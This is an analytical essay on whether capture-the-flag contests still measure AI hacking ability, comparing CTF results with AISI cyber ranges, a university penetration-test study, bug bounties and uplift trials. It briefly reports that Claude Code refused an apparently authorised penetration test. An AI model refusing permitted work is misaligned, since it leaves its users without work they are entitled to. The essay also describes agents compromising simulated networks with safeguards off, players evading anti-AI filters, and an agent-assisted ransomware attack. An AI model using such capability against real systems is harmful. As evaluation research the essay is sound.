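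Much of this dispute is about whether contests are still fun and fair. What the scoreboard measures matters more for AI testing, and some people who want to save the format agree with the essay on that point. The security company OtterSec has set aside $100,000 for contests that try something new. Debono (2026) writes in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* that a Jeopardy leaderboard increasingly measures how much a team can spend on AI.

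Debono blames scoring that marks challenges only as solved or unsolved, because once most teams solve everything, only luck and budget separate them. He built a challenge with a sliding scale instead. Teams had to reverse engineer a shooting game, then write cheats and bots to beat one another. He thinks the scores reflected each team's effort well, but he doesn't know how to do the same for web, cryptography or binary exploitation. Such a score would have no ceiling, which would help in measuring strong agents, but it would depend on that day's opponents, as attack-defence scores do.

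The strongest contests may remain useful tests for longer. Include Security's tester writes that AI can't solve most hxp and DEF CON challenges by itself, although it could apparently solve hxp's cryptography challenges by December 2025. The DEF CON evidence is from August 2025, which is already old for judging current AI ability.

### Rules that might restore the comparison

Organisers have tried many ways to limit AI use, or at least find out who is using it. On Hack The Box, they can ban AI (the default), make it optional or require it, according to *MCP Server options for admins*. The ban switches off the platform's own connection for AI models, but players can still copy a challenge into a chatbot.

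Apvrille lists about forty possible measures, nearly all with drawbacks. The ones below include examples from *Chain of Thought F's everybody* (Apvrille and Cauquil, 2026).

| Measure | Tried in 2026 at | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Players report AI use when they submit a flag | NorthSec | They can lie, and "AI helped a bit" is hard to classify |
| The server looks for the names that AI tools send with their requests | FCSC | Covers only challenges that players reach on a server |
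| A filtering service blocks AI traffic to the challenge server | Hack10 | Players can route around it |
| The challenge runs on a device with no network connection | Ph0wn | Works well, but suits few kinds of challenge |

Other contests rely on trust. LakeCTF bans generative AI but says it won't enforce the ban, since a determined player could always run a model on their own machine. It compares the ban to the older rule against sharing flags, which organisers can't fully enforce either.

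A separate division looks more promising for research because both groups can attempt the same challenges at the same time. In 2026, UMassCTF ran an "Old Fashioned" division with identical challenges and its own scoreboard, but no prizes, so that nobody had a reason to cheat. However, it encouraged players to use chatbots for explaining ideas, writing scripts and fixing errors, and banned only agents that solve a challenge with no real human involvement. Its teams therefore weren't an unaided human baseline, and, as in NeuroGrid, they chose which group to join. KalmarCTF tried a similar low-AI bracket that year, and several players praised it in comments on CTFtime.

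In-person finals give organisers much more control. At LakeCTF's final, 80 people in ten teams had eight hours for about 20 challenges. The winners scored 1,843 points and the last team 657, according to EPFL, so the scores separated the teams, as picoCTF's did before 2026. Some of this gap may come from the scoring, because Debono says LakeCTF made hard challenges worth far more than easy ones. An AI agent could not attempt every challenge. One had players fish a plastic duck out of a paddling pool with string, and another used the arcade game Mortal Kombat. A researcher would have to exclude these before comparing an agent's score with the teams' scores.

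Some organisers have instead built contests for agents. In iCTF's 2026 edition, participants wrote agents and uploaded them to an environment where the agents had to work alone (iCTF, 2026). In the high school division, 16 of the 39 challenges were of this type, according to the ACTION Institute (2026), which helps run the contest. HalCTF, planned for DEF CON in August 2026, requires every agent to reach its model through a central service so that no team gains an advantage from better hardware, according to Forkast. This is a good way to compare harnesses, but with no human players it can't show how agents compare with people.

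Results from a contest designed to defeat AI are harder to interpret. CTFtime's *Anti-Slop CTF 2026* (2026) describes one whose challenges resist automation and reward human intuition. If organisers keep only the challenges that current agents fail, that selection almost guarantees that people will beat agents. The result would then reflect the choice of challenges more than the agents' hacking ability. Ordinary contests will have a milder form of this bias as challenge authors increasingly test their drafts against the latest models.

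### Human times from before capable agents

To keep the human baseline from shifting as more players use AI, researchers can use human results from before agents were good at hacking. Cybench's first-solve times are the best-known example.

People can misread human solve times. Security Boulevard's *The Death of the CTF* (2026) says Cybench found that strong models solved professional-level tasks at speeds comparable to 11-minute human solves. But the 11 minutes measures the difficulty of the task, not the speed of the model. In Cybench's first experiments, the hardest task that any model solved unaided had taken the fastest human team 11 minutes.

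It is also unclear how far back a researcher has to go to find human times unaffected by AI. picoCTF's results on hard challenges look stable until 2025, so earlier times for those are probably safe to use. According to *The CTF scene is dead*, players were already pasting medium cryptography challenges into ChatGPT in the GPT-4 period, so the cut-off for those should be earlier. An earlier cut-off makes it less likely that the human times reflect AI help, but more likely that the AI being tested saw the challenges in training.

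Researchers could instead pay experts to solve new challenges under observation, without AI. AISI already times experts on part of its private task set. Testing experts this way is expensive, and few can solve the hardest challenges. It may also become less realistic as fewer professionals work without AI.

A cheaper approach would be to use an agent to measure the people. An organiser could enter the same agent every year, with the same model, harness and budget. If it solved a similar share of the challenges each time but its rank kept falling, the other competitors would have improved. The agent would need to use a model that anyone can download and keep, because companies withdraw older models. Researchers could then correct a new agent's rank for the change in the competition, much as economists correct prices for inflation, though they wouldn't know why the competitors had improved.

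### Who will write the next challenges

All of these tests need a steady supply of new challenges, and most people who write challenges write them for other players. Debono describes writers who spend months on a new idea, then see a model released the day before the contest solve it at once. If teams hand the challenge to an agent, the writer also gets no feedback from people who struggled with it. He thinks the community renews itself through players who become writers, so fewer committed players now could mean fewer good challenges in a few years.

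Apvrille, who is much more relaxed about AI than Debono, also finds that challenge authors mind its use more than players do. LakeCTF gives challenge authors' motivation as one reason for its AI ban. *The CTF scene is dead* reports that PlaidCTF, one of the two contests in which Claude scored zero in 2025, is no longer running.

Some evidence points the other way. picoCTF added four blockchain challenges in 2026, and they drew 4,460 solves and ratings above 90%, so people still enjoy new material. OtterSec's fund is also providing money, and Anthropic paid for iCTF's high school prizes. AI developers need fresh tests and could pay challenge writers directly. But if they keep those challenges private, no human teams will attempt them, and the tests will lose the direct comparison with humans that makes live contests useful.

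The supply of new challenges will probably last, since schools and training platforms need them anyway. But challenges hard enough to separate the best agents from one another, and from the best people, are likely to run short much sooner. Debono thinks authors can't solve this by making challenges ever harder, because new models would keep catching up and the contests would become less fun for people. Apvrille suggests tasks such as writing the smallest possible program, because AI isn't yet very good at optimising. Debono expects these to fail too, because models are good at improving a score step by step.

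Tests with live defenders would be harder to exhaust, because the defenders can adapt. But Sperisen and colleagues warn that such tests are significantly more complex and expensive to build, and that the results depend on how good the defenders are.

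## Tests on simulated networks and real systems

Tests with live defenders are still rare, but several other designs go beyond single puzzles. AISI builds simulated company networks. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere have compared agents with professionals on a working university network. Companies have also entered agents in bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. Each design covers some, but not all, of the parts of an attack that CTF challenges leave out.

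### What a flag leaves out

A CTF player knows which program to attack, and most challenges end after the first break-in. Someone breaking into a large organisation may face thousands of machines, most with no useful flaw, and has to decide where to spend time. The first machine seldom holds anything valuable, so the attacker usually has to use it to reach a second, and then a third.

CTF players also don't need to avoid detection. An agent that floods a challenge server with requests loses a few minutes at worst. On a monitored network, the same behaviour could set off an alarm, and a security team could then disconnect the agent or change the passwords it had stolen.

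The biggest difference may be that every CTF challenge has a solution. A player who is stuck knows that it's worth continuing, and the contest website rejects a wrong flag within a second. People who test ordinary software have no such check. Suppose that an agent examines 100 systems, five of which have a serious flaw. It finds four of the five but also reports flaws in 10% of the other 95. Only about 30% of its reports will then be valid:

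4 / (4 + 0.10 × 95) = 4 / 13.5 ≈ 30%

On 100 CTF challenges, which all contain a flaw, the same agent would score 80%, and its tendency to raise false alarms wouldn't show.

Attack-defence contests restore some of what is missing:

| What a real attack requires | Jeopardy contest | Attack-defence contest |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target among many | Missing | Mostly missing, since each team runs only a few known services |
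| Linking steps across machines | Rare | Rare |
| Avoiding detection | Missing | Partly restored, since rivals can record an attack and copy it |
| Coping with defenders | Missing | Restored |
| Rejecting false findings | Missing | Missing, since a stolen flag either scores or doesn't |
| Working without a known solution | Missing | Mostly missing, since organisers write flaws into the services |

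Defenders gain the most, because an attack that worked in one round can fail in the next if the other team has patched its service. But even a very good attack-defence result wouldn't show that an agent could find its way through an unfamiliar company network.

### AISI's first cyber ranges

AISI originally adapted public CTF challenges for its tests. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that AISI moved to building cyber ranges because the challenges were unrealistic, limited in complexity and poor at representing defensive monitoring.

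The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a small company network, and Cooling Tower is an attack on an industrial control system. In both, the agent starts with access to the network and works through a sequence of weaknesses planted by the builders. According to AISI, its ranges at that stage had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for triggering alerts. The ranges therefore tested whether an agent could link many steps, but not whether it could avoid detection.

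The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI later tested a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The earlier version had failed Cooling Tower, but AISI says it got stuck on the ordinary IT sections. Its failure was therefore weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

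Long chains are hard even for an agent that rarely fails. If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing them all is pⁿ. For 32 steps:

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

Here, an improvement from 90% to 99% takes the agent from failing almost every run to completing most of them, though the same improvement might look modest on a set of separate challenges. The formula is only a rough guide, because an agent can often retry a step and, as TechInformed notes, the later checkpoints in The Last Ones need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. Still, the formula helps explain why results on a range can jump suddenly from one model to the next.

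### Zero Energy, a network with no planted route

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 2026) describes the institute's newest range, Zero Energy, as a test of whether models can find and exploit a way through a company network whose security design had been reviewed and which had "no intentionally planted route to compromise".

The fictional company does sensitive commercial research. AISI built its network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that watches individual machines for attacks. The agent starts without login credentials. It is told to gain administrative control of the research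 section's Windows systems but gets no hints.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours, which some headlines report simply as the time it took. Mathur also calls the network "weakly defended", which is how AISI describes The Last Ones.

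According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, which took five months to build. AISI also saw the agents form hypotheses, design experiments to test them and build their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges. CTF challenges with known solutions rarely require this kind of work.

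Twelve successes in twelve runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this network. The repeated successes show that the result wasn't luck, but the model could still fail on a different network with the same level of protection.

### How much easier was it than a real attack?

A misconfigured router made Zero Energy easier than AISI intended. It let the models reach protected internal systems from their starting machine without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, though they still had no passwords. AISI says the models began from "assumed compromise", as if an attacker had already got in.

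The error doesn't explain the whole result, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and failed every time. Exploiting the error isn't unfair either, because real networks also contain mistakes that their owners have missed. But it makes the test poor evidence about getting into a hardened network from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

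Other conditions favoured the models. OpenAI's safeguards against cyber misuse were off. The range had automated protection on individual machines, but no person or AI system responded to alerts. AISI switched off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it didn't work well on the simulated machines. The software also lacked patches from September 2026 onward.

Zero Energy differs from a real company in ways that could make it easier or harder to attack. It has no employees, so an agent can't trick anyone into giving it a password or hide among the activity of ordinary users. The network also lacks the forgotten old systems that make many companies easier to attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports the NCSC's view that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

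AISI says the results should be read as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*. That is reasonable for the models' performance in this range, since a better harness, a larger budget or human guidance might improve the results. But the results don't set a floor for attacks on defended organisations, because a security team might have stopped some or all of the runs. The median run lasted more than 15 hours, which would give a team watching the network time to react.

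Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, similarly warns against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some UK company networks by themselves. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, he adds that defenders could detect such attacks, but that this helps only if they respond in time.

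### ARTEMIS and ten professionals

The closest comparison of AI agents with people on a real network is *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Lin, Jones and colleagues had ten security professionals and several agents look for flaws in a university network of about 8,000 machines, where nobody had planted any. The researchers built their own harness, ARTEMIS, which creates sub-agents for separate lines of work and checks possible findings before reporting them.

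ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It reported nine valid flaws, and 82% of its submissions were valid, which implies eleven submissions in total. With so few submissions, its true rate of valid submissions could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 95%. One version of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional.

The agents raised more false alarms than the professionals did. For example, ARTEMIS took a success code from a server as proof that it had logged in with a default password, when the server had only sent it back to the login page. A person looking at the screen would have seen the mistake. ARTEMIS also struggled with tasks that needed a graphical interface. Both weaknesses would matter much less in a typical CTF, where most work happens in a terminal and the website rejects wrong answers.

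The existing harnesses did much worse than ARTEMIS. OpenAI's coding agent Codex and the Cybench agent both finished below most of the professionals. As in Tang and colleagues' campus contest, the result depended heavily on the harness, so ARTEMIS's second place doesn't show what someone could do with an off-the-shelf agent.

The professionals' ranking might also have been different with more time. They worked for about ten hours each, while a commercial test of a network this size would often take a week or more, and a longer test might have helped those following up harder leads. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and let through activity they would normally have stopped, so the study measured how well people and agents find flaws, not how well they avoid getting caught.

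### What a bug bounty ranking rewards

Bug bounties test agents on real products at a much larger scale. HackerOne, which runs them for companies, ranks participants by the reputation they earn from their reports. In June 2025 XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, announced that its agent had reached first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard.

XBOW's *The road to Top 1* (2025) gives unusually detailed figures on the nearly 1,060 reports the company had submitted. Companies had fixed 130 of the flaws and accepted another 303 as genuine, most of which they had not yet fixed. Another 208 reports were duplicates, 209 were merely informative and 36 did not apply. Companies had by then accepted 41% of the reports and closed slightly more without recognising a new flaw. Duplicates are often real flaws that somebody else reported first, so they should not be counted as false alarms.

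XBOW says the agent made every finding automatically, but its staff reviewed the reports before submission to comply with HackerOne's rules. The published figures therefore don't measure how many false findings the agent produced before this review.

Tenzai, whose agent ranked in the top 1% on six CTF platforms, had argued that bug bounties reward breadth over depth. For example, suppose an agent examines 1,000 websites and finds a simple flaw in 5% of them, which gives it 50 reports. An expert who spends the same time on one well-protected product might find two serious flaws that no scanner would. If a simple flaw earns one reputation point and a serious flaw earns five, the agent gets 50 points and the expert gets 10.

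The argument is fair, and it applies equally to Tenzai's own HackerOne ranking and XBOW's. But breadth still has some value as a measure of offensive ability, because criminals who don't care which company they rob also benefit from searching thousands of targets cheaply. A bounty ranking is better evidence of that threat than of the ability to break into one chosen organisation.

A bounty hunter must also avoid causing damage and normally stops after proving that a flaw exists, so HackerOne's ranking leaves out most of what an attacker does after getting in. Unlike set challenges, it does reflect how well a hacker chooses targets, works without knowing whether a flaw exists and avoids false reports.

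### An able agent and an able novice

So far these tests have measured what an agent does mostly by itself. Governments also want to know how much AI helps a person with little skill. Researchers call this help uplift:

uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without it

RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial, commissioned by the UK government's AISI, in which 157 participants attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. The trial focused on lower-skilled attackers. Random assignment is a major advantage over NeuroGrid, where teams chose for themselves whether to use AI.

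This appears to be the study that Sperisen and colleagues describe, in which AI brought no statistically significant benefit. But a trial of this size can miss a fairly large effect. If half of the participants had AI and 20% of the others solved a given challenge, about 40% of those with AI would have to solve it for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The result is evidence against a huge benefit from the models of that time, but not against a moderate one.

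Claude Code with newer models later solved the same challenges with almost no human help, so the low scores in the trial did not reflect the limit of what AI could do. A novice who asks a chatbot for advice has to understand the answer and carry it out, while one who starts a capable agent may only need to describe the goal.

Autonomous ability and uplift can therefore differ widely, but the gap should narrow as agents need less help. If a novice working alone succeeds 5% of the time and an agent working alone succeeds 60%, the novice could gain up to 55 percentage points by leaving the agent to work. The novice would need access to a model that doesn't refuse the task and enough skill to set the agent up. Zero Energy tested neither requirement, because AISI had OpenAI's safeguards switched off and ran the agents itself.

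Security companies have begun to report people using agents in real attacks. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, from Palo Alto Networks' research arm Unit 42, describes a ransomware case in which a human attacker used several agents against a company's defences. Unit 42 estimates that the work would normally have taken human operators about two weeks. The attacker described the use of AI during ransom negotiations, and had an obvious reason to sound formidable. One successful case also can't show how often such attacks fail, and failed attempts are rarely investigated.

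### Gains to defenders

A test that scores only attacks doesn't measure how the same abilities can help defence. An agent that finds a flaw can help a criminal exploit it or help the owner fix it, and the attack score is the same in both cases.

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, scored both finding and fixing software flaws. The finalists' automated systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of those, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*. The gap matters because an attacker only needs to find a flaw, and the fifth that the systems found but could not patch would remain open until a person wrote a patch.

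AISI has also tested agents on its own cloud systems. It says the agents found real configuration errors, including a weakness that took five steps to exploit, for less than £150 in model costs. Methods that involved more human work gave clearer and more useful results, which suggests that defenders also get more from an agent if they have the skill to guide it.

Automated defenders might lower attack scores. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* claims that attackers' success fell to between 0% and 55% when an automated defender closed ports and changed rules during the attack. Alias Robotics sells such systems, and the wide spread suggests that the effect depended heavily on the network. Even so, the claim is a reason to treat success on an undefended network as an upper estimate of success on the same network with a defender.

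Defence is also hard to judge from simulations. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) says that testing in synthetic environments gives only a limited understanding of how models perform in practice, and the UK government has begun trying frontier models in its own cyber defence.

### Does CTF success predict success elsewhere?

The best evidence would come from testing many systems on both new CTF challenges and realistic networks. Only a few systems have results of both kinds, and most of those results come from AISI or companies.

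The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6% in AISI's hardest category of self-contained CTF tasks, a difference within the margin of error. On The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 completed 3 of 10 attempts and the newer version of Mythos Preview completed 6. Chance could also explain this larger gap, because two equally good models that each complete about half of their attempts would differ by at least three completions in about a quarter of such comparisons. The two tests' results are therefore compatible, but they are too noisy to show that one test predicts the other.

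Comparing old models with new ones could make CTF scores look like better predictors of range scores than they are. Newer models do better at almost everything, so the two scores would rise together even if the tests needed quite different skills. GPT-4o averaged 1.7 steps on The Last Ones with 10 million tokens, and Claude Opus 4.6, released eighteen months later, averaged 9.8. CTF scores rose over the same period, as did scores in mathematics and programming. A CTF score is useful as a predictor only if it predicts range scores better than a model's release date does.

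Results from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, hint that short tasks may overstate some systems' hacking ability. The Decoder's headline says these models match the frontier cyber performance of four months earlier, but the article reports a lag of about seven months on The Last Ones. If the four months refer mainly to self-contained tasks, as seems likely, the open models were closer to the frontier on those than on a long attack. AISI hadn't tuned its tests for the open models, which may explain part of the difference.

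Irregular, the testing company that works with OpenAI, gave the same models three kinds of test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports these results:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, well-defined tasks | – | 20 of 22 solved at least once |
| Complete attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |

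GPT-6 Astra did better than Sol on all three tests, so they rank the two models the same way. Success rates fell from 91% to 38% as the tests became more realistic, though part of the drop comes from the scoring, because the first figure counts a task as solved after a single success. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges on real systems, a limit that the first row alone doesn't show.

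Success on one range doesn't guarantee success on another. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completed The Last Ones but never solved Zero Energy. The two networks differ both in their protection and in whether someone deliberately included an attack route, so we can't tell from these results which difference stopped the model.

A low CTF score seems to carry over to real systems. The Cybench agent was the weakest of the four harnesses in the campus contest and finished below most of the professionals on the university network. Claude Code did well in the campus contest but refused to take part in the university test with its standard settings. Whatever its skill, the same system can respond very differently to a puzzle labelled as a game and a request to break into 8,000 real machines.

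XBOW's agent did well in both settings. In 2024 the company reported that the agent had solved 85% of 104 new web challenges in 28 minutes, the same share as the best of five professionals solved in 40 hours. Less than a year later, the agent topped the US bug bounty leaderboard. However, both tests concentrate on web applications, and XBOW kept developing the agent between them, so the results are better evidence that skill transfers between two kinds of web testing than that it transfers to whole networks.

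Tests on real software can also become outdated. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of known software flaws, but 39% on a version rebuilt from flaws published in the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, since the old version no longer separated strong models. Contamination may also have contributed to the gap, as it may have in Lee and colleagues' comparison of old and new CTF challenges.

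A direct test of whether CTF results predict performance on networks would use models released within a few months of one another. Researchers would run each model in the same harness, on new CTF challenges and on several networks that differ in size and protection, and compare the two rankings. With ten models, the rank correlation would have to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Adding a security team to some of the networks would show whether the models that solve the most challenges are also the hardest to stop.
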